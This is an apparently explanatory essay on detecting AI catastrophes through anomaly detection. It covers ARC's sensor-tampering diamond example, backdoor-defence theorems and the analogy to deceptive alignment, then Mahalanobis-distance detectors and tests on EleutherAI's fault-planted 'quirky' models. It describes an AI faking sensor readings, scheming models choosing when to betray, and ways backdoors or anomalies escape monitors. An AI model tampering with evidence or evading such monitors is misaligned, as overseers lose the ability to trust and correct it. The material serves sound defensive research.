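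The Alignment Research Center's test starts with explanations that cover nearly all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set and also cover each sensor's reading on the new input. It checks whether every such explanation also accounts for the two readings occurring together. If the diamond is really there, every one of them must, however strangely the AI defended it. If the AI faked both readings, an explanation can leave out the coincidence and still cover nearly all of the agreement on the trusted set, because the two sensors almost never went wrong together there.

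Matolcsi presented a simpler version, which deletes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the predicted readings still agree. One of Xu's examples shows how this could work. A robber is coming, and the AI can pull five levers for $1 each. Levers 1 to 3 together build a wall that stops the robber, lever 4 fakes the camera reading, and lever 5 fakes the scale reading. Faking both readings costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan that looks good will choose tampering.

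| Levers pulled | Camera | Scale | Readings agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (wall) | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| 1 and 2 (part of the wall) | No diamond | No diamond | Yes |
| 4 and 5 (tampering) | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| 4 (half of the tampering) | Diamond | No diamond | No |

Incomplete tampering makes the sensor readings contradict each other. An incomplete wall lets the robber take the diamond, but the readings are still consistent. Similarly, the diamond might be lost with only half the swarm of nanobots, but the camera and scale readings would not conflict.

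Matolcsi called the idea clever but doubted that it would work in general. Suppose a robber attacks both the vault and its sensors, and an honest AI defends all of them. With half of the AI's actions deleted, the robber might fake one reading but not the other, and the test would then flag the AI for the robber's tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

A dishonest AI can pass by hiring people to fake every reading. Deleting the payment stops all of the tampering and keeping it allows all of it, so there may be no way to stop only some of it. ARC might get around this by deleting parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will fake the camera reading", rather than the AI's own actions. Matolcsi couldn't see how that would work. An explanation of an honest defence also relies on facts such as gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether the predicted picture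 would stay coherent if that fact were deleted.

Another problem is that a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, though Matolcsi expected some efficient search to be enough. He was more concerned that nobody had worked out how to connect the test to ARC's explanations. Christiano himself had mostly set the approach aside until it was clearer how those explanations would work. The test also catches only an AI that fakes evidence. It would miss an AI whose first hostile act is already a catastrophe, because that AI has no need to fool the cameras.

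### One result, two mechanisms

An anomaly can be hard to see even in a complete record of a computation. For example, the prime 563 and the composite Carmichael number 561 both pass the Fermat primality test. With base 2, the test divides 2⁵⁶³ by 563 and 2⁵⁶¹ by 561, and both divisions leave a remainder of 2.

The computations differ a few steps earlier. A standard way to calculate the remainder of 2⁵⁶¹ is repeated squaring, which passes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰. When divided by 561, these leave remainders of 263, 166, 67 and 1. So 67 × 67 leaves a remainder of 1, which means 561 divides 67² − 1, or 66 × 68. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but 561 divides neither 66 nor 68, so 561 can't be prime. In the calculation for 563, the remainder that squares to 1 is 562, one less than 563, which is consistent with 563 being prime.

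This is the idea behind the Rabin–Miller test, one of the stronger tests the Alignment Research Center discusses. If we treat the remainders as activations, they contain evidence that 561 is not prime, because 67 comes just before a 1. A detector that measured how far each remainder was from its usual values would not flag 67, which is not unusual in itself. Only someone who knows some number theory would think to look at what comes after it. People knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found the stronger tests.

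Composite numbers that pass the Fermat test for every a, such as 561, are rare, but a search can find them. Suppose a program searches for a multiple of 3, greater than 3, that passes the test for every a. All such multiples are composite, so the program can only return one of these rare numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Christiano worries that something similar could happen when an AI searches for plans. If few honest plans satisfy a demanding request but many plans that corrupt the sensors do, the search will tend to find the corrupt ones.

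If no efficient test could tell the two kinds of plan apart, anomaly detection would fail. Developers also couldn't train a model to report tampering, because training would have to find such a test. One alternative Christiano considers is to make the sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the task honestly is easier.

### What the backdoor theorems prove

Some limits on detection are provable. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game about a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. It has four steps:

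1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss gives the defender either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees a full description of the function, can draw random examples, and must accept or reject.

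The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ on a single input and use either as the original, so the defender could only guess.

The first theorem uses the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can reach is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)) as the VC dimension grows, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". This confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1/VC(F).

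The defender can win by training new functions on samples from the suspect function and taking a majority vote. Each new function is trained on about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that they probably include no input where f and f* disagree. The defender rejects the given input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in ten million, each new function would need about two million examples. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 0.15%.

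Other results cover defenders with limited time. A class is "efficiently defendable" if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some method wins with confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues prove that:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples, with high probability and small error whatever the distribution (efficient PAC learning), then F is efficiently defendable.
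- The converse fails in the random oracle model, where programs can consult a shared random function. With probability 1 − O(2^(−n^c)) for every c, there is a class that is quick to evaluate and efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.
- If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable.
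- For uniformly random inputs, decision trees with at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in n, are efficiently defendable by a method that draws no examples and takes about as long as evaluating one tree.

At first the voting result looks like good news about treacherous turns. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so a network with a trillion parameters would need an ε well below one in a trillion. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that this is reasonable to assume, because a model that misbehaved much more often would do so during training, and training would remove the behaviour. (This supposes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.)

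But the voting method works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger. A scheming model chooses when to act by reasoning about its situation, and a copy trained on its answers could learn to scheme for the same reasons. ARC therefore thinks the method exploits a flaw in the analogy. The method also compares outputs, not activations, so it does not support the second premise.

The result about circuits is a worst case. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and flips its output on the trigger, which is one of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Obfuscation then scrambles the circuit without changing what it does, so that nobody can efficiently find the altered point, and no polynomial-time defender can do more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

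Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so under those assumptions no efficient detector can protect every network an attacker might build. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction. They find a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, because trained networks are already hard to understand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* notes that adversaries can weaken detectors that read a model's internal representations by optimising against them. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the whole training process. In the circuit example, a defender who had the secret key could easily spot the trigger.

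The decision-tree method is the closest of these to the original proposal, because it examines how the function reached its answer. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender flags any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. Suppose ε is one in a trillion and each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. If the trigger reached a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree, the trees would disagree on at least 1/2^(j+k) of all inputs. So j + k must be at least 40, and one of the leaves must be at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

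The same approach, with a detector that flags any component whose inputs are rare, does not work for every function. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read. The original function outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored function also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. With 30 bits, the two disagree on only one input in about a billion, which is the backdoor's trigger. Read found a way to write the backdoored function so that, on random inputs, every component receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no component receives anything unusual on the trigger. If the formula is written in a more obvious way, one part of it switches on only about once in 500 million random inputs, which makes the backdoor easy to see.

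Read's example shows that behaviour can be rare even when nothing rare happens in any single component. A detector that looks at several activations together may do better, depending on how it combines them. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* warns that a simple outlier detector may treat every direction in activation space as equally important, and that the anomaly may be a nonlinear function of the activations, such as the product of three of them.

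Suppose three activations are always 1 or −1, their product is always 1 on the trusted set, and the four combinations that satisfy this are equally common. Then each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. A new input gives (−1, −1, −1), which never occurred on the trusted set because its product is −1. Any score that uses only the averages and pairwise correlations will still rate it exactly as normal as (1, 1, 1).

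## Mahalanobis distance: how the score is computed

The most common score built from averages and pairwise correlations is the Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures how far a new set of activations is from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction. It takes little compute, so it is a natural way to test the third premise, that a quickly computed score can distinguish ordinary behaviour from a catastrophe.

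### The procedure

To build a detector of this kind, a developer would:

1. Choose which layers to record, and at which tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes).
2. Run the model on n trusted examples. At each chosen layer this gives n vectors x₁, ..., xₙ, each with d activations.
3. Calculate each layer's mean vector μ and its d × d covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the examples. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries show which activations rise and fall together.
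4. When a new input produces activations x, calculate the distance D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
5. Combine the distances from the different layers into one score.
6. Score some trusted examples that played no part in step 3, and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them exceed it.

Many papers leave out the square root in step 4. For a single layer this doesn't change which inputs score higher, so the AUROC stays the same.

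The choice of layers matters because a failure may show up in some layers but not others. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the signal from backdoors was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. The paper's detector therefore covers every layer, at the last token of the prompt.

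*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, instead averages the activations over all of a prompt's tokens. This dilutes brief anomalies, since one strange token in a prompt of 1,000 shifts the average by only a thousandth of the change in that token's activations. Scoring every token separately avoids the dilution but produces more false alarms. If the threshold flags 1% of harmless tokens, and tokens are independent, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing. A better approach is to take the highest token score in each answer and set the threshold on those scores.

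Combining distances from different layers is difficult without examples of failure. *DUP* (2025), a defence against backdoors, combines the distances from a few layers, which someone has to select. Adding up the distances from every layer avoids that choice, but neighbouring layers often have similar activations, so a plain sum can count the same anomaly many times. The detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* first converts each layer's distance into standard deviations from its usual value. It then uses a second covariance matrix, computed from these layer scores, to allow for the overlap.

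The last step is to set a threshold on the score. If 100 of 10,000 held-out trusted examples exceed the threshold, it should flag about 1% of similar harmless cases. But this rate doesn't show how many failures the detector will catch, because the threshold was chosen without any examples of failures.

### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. They nearly always rise and fall together. For a point (a, b), the formula in step 4 works out to

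D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both √8, or about 2.83, from the mean in ordinary distance. For (2, 2), D² is 0.8/0.19 = 4.21, so the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.05. For (2, −2), D² is 15.2/0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.94.

The second point is much more suspicious because the two activations have moved in opposite directions, which they rarely do on the trusted set. The variance is 1.9 along the line where both rise together but only 0.1 perpendicular to it, so the second point's distance of 2.83 from the mean is nearly nine standard deviations. Checking each activation separately would miss this, because 2 and −2 are each only two standard deviations from the mean.

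The same description works in any number of dimensions. The trusted activations always have a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which they are uncorrelated. D² is the sum, over these directions, of the squared distance from the mean along each direction divided by the variance in that direction.

### How a large shift can disappear

A layer of the language model Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations, and so 4,096 principal components. If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), each component adds 1 on average to a harmless input's squared distance. The squared distance therefore averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.

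Suppose a failure shifts the activations by five standard deviations in one direction and otherwise leaves them alone. Fewer than one harmless input in a million moves that far in that direction, so anyone who watched it alone would notice at once. But the shift adds only about 25 to a total that routinely varies by 90. Keeping fewer directions makes it easier to see, provided that the right one is among them:

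| Directions kept | Harmless average of D² | Standard deviation | Average with the shift | AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 90 | 4,121 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 64 | 64 | 11 | 89 | 0.91 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 26 | above 0.99 | 99% |

If the failure lies in a discarded direction, it adds nothing to the score. The AUROC then falls to 0.5, and no threshold detects the failure better than chance. In the example with two activations, a developer who kept only the direction with the most variance would give (2, −2) a distance of zero, the most normal score possible.

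More dimensions can also help. If a failure shifted the activations by just half a standard deviation in all 4,096 directions, it would add 1,024 to the squared distance, more than eleven times the usual variation. So the full distance is good at catching small changes across all directions but tends to miss a large change in just one. It's hard to know in advance which kind of change a catastrophe would produce.

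There also seems to be no general rule for which directions to keep. Much of the early evidence comes from using image classifiers for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and then gave it photographs from the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variance but looked alike in the rest, which still added so much to the total distance that the AUROC was only 0.75.

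*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) found that the directions with the most variance were less useful for detecting anomalies than the rest. The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the anomalies were photographs of house numbers. The nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of it and were enough to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs with 94.1% accuracy. A detector that used only those nine had an AUROC of 0.88. A detector that used only the other 503 had an AUROC of 0.94 and did as well as one that used all 512.

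Both findings could be true, since the most useful directions might come after the first nine but within the first 120. The two experiments also used different anomalies. For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the clearest signs of misbehaviour appear in the dimensions that vary least on ordinary inputs, though it scores the change from one layer to the next rather than the activations themselves. A developer who kept only the top principal components would probably discard those dimensions.

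### Estimating the covariance from too few examples

The developer has to estimate about 8.4 million distinct entries in the covariance matrix of 4,096 activations from the trusted set. Two points in a plane lie on a line, so a sample of two shows no variance perpendicular to that line. Similarly, 1,000 trusted examples can vary in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the formula would divide by zero.

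Having more examples than dimensions makes the formula usable but not accurate. Suppose the 4,096 activations are independent, each with a true variance of 1, and there are 8,192 examples. By chance, the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9 depending on the direction. The formula gives far too much weight to directions that happened to vary little in those examples. The squared distance averages about 4,096 on the examples used for the estimate, but about 8,200 on new harmless examples. A threshold set on the original examples would make the detector flag nearly everything, which is why step 6 uses held-out data.

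The usual remedy is shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, mix the estimated matrix S with the identity matrix I, which has equal variance in every direction and no correlations:

Σ* = (1 − ρ)S + ρmI

Here m is the average variance, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that their formula calculates from the data. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that the principal components stay the same. Their variances move towards the average and can no longer be zero, so the matrix always has an inverse, even with far more dimensions than examples.

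Ledoit and Wolf chose ρ to make the matrix as accurate as possible on average. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) describes a version that doesn't move all the variances by the same rule and can be considerably more accurate. The simple version already gives most of the benefit when there are many dimensions for each example. Both methods are designed to make the matrix accurate, not to catch as many failures as possible.

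Another remedy is to use only some of the principal components. For one of their detectors, Johnston and colleagues had few examples relative to the number of dimensions and kept only the directions in which the trusted activations varied at all. This avoids dividing by zero, but the score then excludes movement in the other directions, which is a strong reason for suspicion because no trusted example moved that way. Shrinkage would give those directions a small variance, so an input that moved along them would get a high score.

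The last remedy is to ignore correlations and keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*. The developer then has just 4,096 variances to estimate. The remedies give quite different answers for the two points from the earlier example:

| Covariance used | Distance of (2, 2) | Distance of (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 2.05 | 8.94 |
| Shrinkage with ρ = 0.2 | 2.16 | 5.35 |
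| First principal component only | 2.05 | 0 |
| Diagonal only | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Developers can combine these methods. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), reduces the activations to their principal components and then applies shrinkage. It also fits a second Gaussian to malicious examples, so it isn't purely an anomaly detector.

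### The cost of scoring

Most of the computation in scoring is multiplying a vector of 4,096 activations by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which takes about 17 million multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. Scoring one layer at every token therefore adds about 0.2% to the model's computation, and scoring 32 layers adds about 7%. The 32 matrices take about 2 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per number.

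The shortcuts take even less computation. Scoring one layer takes about 260,000 multiplications with 64 principal components, or about 8,000 with a diagonal matrix. Inverting a full matrix takes around 70 billion, about as many as the model does for nine tokens, but the developer does this only once per layer.

The Mahalanobis distance is easily fast enough compared with ARC's hypothetical slow detector, which uses a thousand times as much compute as the model it checks. The third premise also requires the score to be high for the right inputs, which remains in doubt. Most of the variants since 2018 are attempts to improve which inputs score high.

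### Distance from the nearest category

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) made the distance a standard tool for neural networks. For image classifiers, Lee et al. computed a separate mean for each category and a single covariance matrix shared by all categories. An image's score was its distance from the nearest category mean.

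Using a separate mean for each group of trusted examples can help detect an input that falls in a gap between groups. In the earlier example of an activation that is always between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, a value of 5 had a distance of zero from the overall mean. If each range has its own mean and the values are spread evenly, 5 is 2.6 standard deviations from either mean, while no trusted value is more than about 1.7 from the mean of its own range.

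In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as anomalies. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the anomalies. Adding scores from other layers raised this to 91.5%. Instead adjusting each image slightly towards its nearest category before scoring raised it to 92.3%, and using both changes raised it to 96.4%. Much of the method's early success came from these additions to the basic formula. Adjusting the inputs also takes extra passes through the network, and it is harder to do with text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

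Lee and colleagues' other addition was a small classifier that decides how much weight each layer gets. It has to be trained on examples of anomalies, a weakness that matters more for catastrophes. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested what happens when the real anomalies are of a different kind from those examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a detector tuned on photographs from a set called LSUN recognised other LSUN photographs with an AUROC of 0.98. When they tuned it on house numbers instead, its AUROC on LSUN was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A developer who tunes a detector on staged failures could have the same problem.

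In the same experiments, Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a single mean for the whole trusted set worked about as well as a separate mean for each category, with an AUROC of 0.94 either way in the basic house-number test. This is encouraging for language models, which don't sort their inputs into fixed categories. Categories are still useful where they exist. *AdaptiveGuard* has one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags a prompt as unfamiliar if it is far from both.

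### Subtracting the uninformative part

Ren and colleagues designed the relative Mahalanobis distance to keep uninformative directions from obscuring the others. It is the squared distance to a category's Gaussian minus the squared distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the data. In a direction where the categories don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel.

In a simulation where anomalies differed from normal data in only one direction, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. On the CIFAR photographs, the AUROC rose only from 0.75 to 0.81. With BERT, an early language model, the AUROC for recognising unfamiliar types of user request rose from 0.75 to 0.92. But after Ren and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the familiar types, both versions of the score had an AUROC of 0.98. They suspected that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions.

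They also found that the plain distance could become a worse detector as the model improved. In a network that classified DNA sequences, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance improved along with the network. A developer who uses the plain distance may therefore have to retest the detector after every round of training.

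The relative distance needs at least two categories, because with only one the two Gaussians are identical and the score is always zero. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by instead subtracting the squared distance calculated with only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the example with two activations, (2, 2) scores 4.2 − 8 = −3.8, and (2, −2) scores 80 − 8 = 72. The score is high only when a point is unusual because of how the activations are correlated.

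Bai and colleagues fitted the score to a language model's activations on ordinary requests for help, then tested whether it could pick out prompts from a separate dataset of harmful requests, without showing the detector any harmful requests beforehand. Larger models gave better results, and the middle layers of the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of about 0.85. This rose to 0.94 when they showed the detector ten harmful prompts. A model with 13 million parameters, also given ten harmful prompts, reached 0.86, slightly higher than the model 4,000 times larger had reached without them.

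This was an early sign that the approach could work on language models, but the anomalies were unusual requests rather than unusual behaviour by the model. The detector would flag a request for bomb-making instructions whether the model complied or refused. Johnston and colleagues also tried the modified score on models they had fine-tuned to give wrong answers in some contexts. It did worse than the ordinary distance, so they dropped it.

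### Removing the length of the vector

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the distance works well for some image models and badly for others that classify images just as accurately. In the models where it worked badly, the length of the activation vector varied far more than it would if the activations were Gaussian. Longer vectors got higher scores whether or not the image was an anomaly, and anomalies with short vectors were mistaken for normal images.

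A plain black image, for example, should be easy to distinguish from a photograph, but it tends to produce weak activations and therefore a short vector. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple artificial images like this. On the SwinV2 model, the ordinary distance failed ten of the tests, missing at least 10% of the images in each.

They fix this by dividing every activation vector by its length before calculating anything else. With this change, SwinV2 passed all 17 tests. They also tried the method on 44 image models and five sets of more realistic anomalies, with thresholds that flagged 5% of ordinary images. The average share of anomalies missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The method improved detection for 41 of the models, and two of the three exceptions had vectors whose lengths already behaved normally.

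A detector meant to catch every catastrophe still misses far too many anomalies if it misses a third of them. Dividing by length also discards the activation's magnitude. The activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the detector would miss a failure that only makes the usual activations stronger.

Anomalies that resemble the training data remain the hardest to catch. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, which raised the average AUROC on a set of such cases from 0.69 to 0.80. Mahalanobis distance also detects some language-model backdoors poorly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, its AUROC was above 0.94 on a backdoor with a simple trigger, once the model had learned the backdoor well, but close to chance on a harder backdoor.

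### Whether distance answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment of this kind can fix the basic problem. People want to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A distance between activations measures only whether the input leads to unusual activations, and either can be true without the other.

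Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. Its training didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so dogs produced much the same activations as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar categories with an AUROC of only 0.54. To find out how much of this kind of error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled activations from normal images and anomalies. Even with this advantage, and with the largest image model they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was below 0.95.

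Their second objection is about uninformative directions. Choosing the number of principal components that worked best for a particular set of anomalies raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but that choice requires examples of the anomalies. The 32 components that worked best for one set made the detector worse at recognising two others.

They also found that a more accurate description of normal activations can make a worse detector. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix estimated on a network's training images with the identity matrix, detection steadily improved even though the fit to normal images steadily worsened. This result conflicts with Kamoi and Kobayashi's house-number test, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.94 and ordinary distance only 0.89. It also means that the amount of shrinkage that best estimates the covariance matrix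 may not give the best detector.

The best score depends on what the anomalies look like. Suppose one activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal inputs, and mean 2 with the same standard deviation on anomalies. Distance from the normal mean gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because −2 and 2 get the same score. Using the activation itself as the score would give 0.92, but choosing that score requires knowing that anomalies have higher values.

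The first objection is less damaging to catastrophe detection than to the task Li and colleagues considered. A catastrophe detector only has to tell whether the model is doing something unusual, not where an input came from, and unusual activations are at least indirect evidence of that. Also, while a classifier can ignore whatever makes dogs different from cats, a model can't carry out a planned betrayal without computing the plan somewhere, so the information should be available to a detector that covers the right layers.

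The objection about uninformative directions applies fully here, because nobody can choose the best directions for detecting a failure that has never happened. Li and colleagues consider adding a category for "anything else", trained on examples of anomalies, but this works only if the examples resemble the anomalies that come later. When they used cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network flagged bottles and cans as anomalies but not hamsters and mice.

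How well the Mahalanobis distance works seems to depend on how much anomalous activations differ from normal ones. Johnston and colleagues compared their language models' average activations when the models answered normally and when they used a faulty rule. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two averages was less than 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was above 10%.

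## Tests on models with planted faults

Nobody can test a detector on a real AI catastrophe, so researchers train faults into models and measure how well a detector detects the faults. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI ran a series of these tests on "quirky" models, which answer questions correctly in some contexts and follow a faulty rule in others.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight language models on each set. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a plausible but often wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers yes if the city is east of Greenwich and no if it is west, which is right for Tokyo but wrong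 for New York and Sydney.

Their detector worked in four steps:

1. At each layer, train a probe to predict the correct answer from the model's activations on Alice's easy questions (the easiest 25%).
2. Collect the probes' outputs for each question, which gives one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian to these numbers on Alice's easy questions, which serve as the trusted set.
4. Score each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean.

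For Mistral 7B, one of the eight models, this replaces about 131,000 activations with 32 numbers. The Gaussian is then easy to estimate, and there are few uninformative directions to obscure a large shift in one of the numbers. The developer has to know the correct answers to the easy questions but doesn't need any examples of Bob's answers.

Mallen and colleagues measured how well the score could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This comparison is demanding because Alice's hard questions, though harmless, are also unlike the trusted set. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was nearly perfect for most of the question sets where the models clearly behaved differently for Bob.

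They also found that a model's middle layers usually still represent the correct answer when the model gives Bob's answer instead. Much of the computation therefore seems to be the same for both names, and the detector has to find the part that differs.

### The names made it too easy

The trusted set contained only prompts with the name Alice, and every faulty answer came from a prompt with the name Bob. A detector could do well by flagging the new name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. Real failures are unlikely to be marked by such an obvious difference in the prompt.

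EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" ones. During fine-tuning, the model learned which kind of answer went with each name. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names. The test used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

The 2023 method did significantly worse with the extra names. The researchers had thought the names might not matter much, since a good probe for the correct answer should ignore who is answering. Johnston and colleagues saw a similar drop when they applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to Mistral's activations. Detection got worse or stayed the same on every question set except modular addition, and it got much worse on many of them.

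### A harder test on two models

Johnston and colleagues used the new names to test about fifteen combinations of features and scores on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted set contained easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with both kinds of name.

They distinguished online from offline detection. In online detection, the detector learns from the trusted set and then scores each new case by itself. This is the relevant setting for catastrophes, because the detector has to catch a failure the first time it happens. In offline detection, the detector also gets the whole batch of test cases, without labels showing which are faulty. This would suit a developer searching a month of logs for misbehaviour that has already happened many times.

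The alternatives to the Mahalanobis distance on activations included:

- The local outlier factor compares how densely trusted examples surround a new point with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. It can flag a point in a gap between two groups, which a distance from the overall mean might miss.
- Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone replaced part of its activations, for example with their average on trusted inputs. The detector then looks for unusual effects on the answer.
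- A sparse autoencoder describes activations as a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. One score counts the active features that were never active on the trusted set.
- A normalising flow is a learned, reversible function that turns the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one, which makes it easier to calculate how unlikely a new point is.

Attribution patching seems the most promising of these in theory, because it accounts for whether the unusual part of the activations affects the output.

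The most successful score was an offline one called quantum entropy. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, used it to find poisoned images in the training data of image classifiers. Johnston and colleagues adapted it roughly as follows:

1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Apply the same rescaling to the new batch and calculate its covariance matrix Σ̃. If the variance in some direction is well above 1, something in the batch is probably pushing activations that way.
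3. Give each rescaled case h the score hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. α controls how much more weight the score gives to directions with extra variance. If α is 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions. If α is extremely large, only the direction with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, which gives the direction with the most variance e⁴ (about 55) times as much weight as a direction whose variance is still 1.

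In the earlier example of a shift of five standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only 0.58. If half the cases in a very large batch have this shift and nothing else changes, quantum entropy raises the AUROC above 0.99.

But if only one case in 10,000 has the shift, it adds 0.25% to the variance in that direction. The score would probably miss this, because the random error in a variance estimated from 10,000 cases is about 1.4%. Quantum entropy is good for finding a fault that is already common, but it offers little help in detecting a first catastrophe.

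### Results

The main results, averaged over the question sets, were:

| Setting | Features | Score | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Online | Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
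| Online | Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Online | Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

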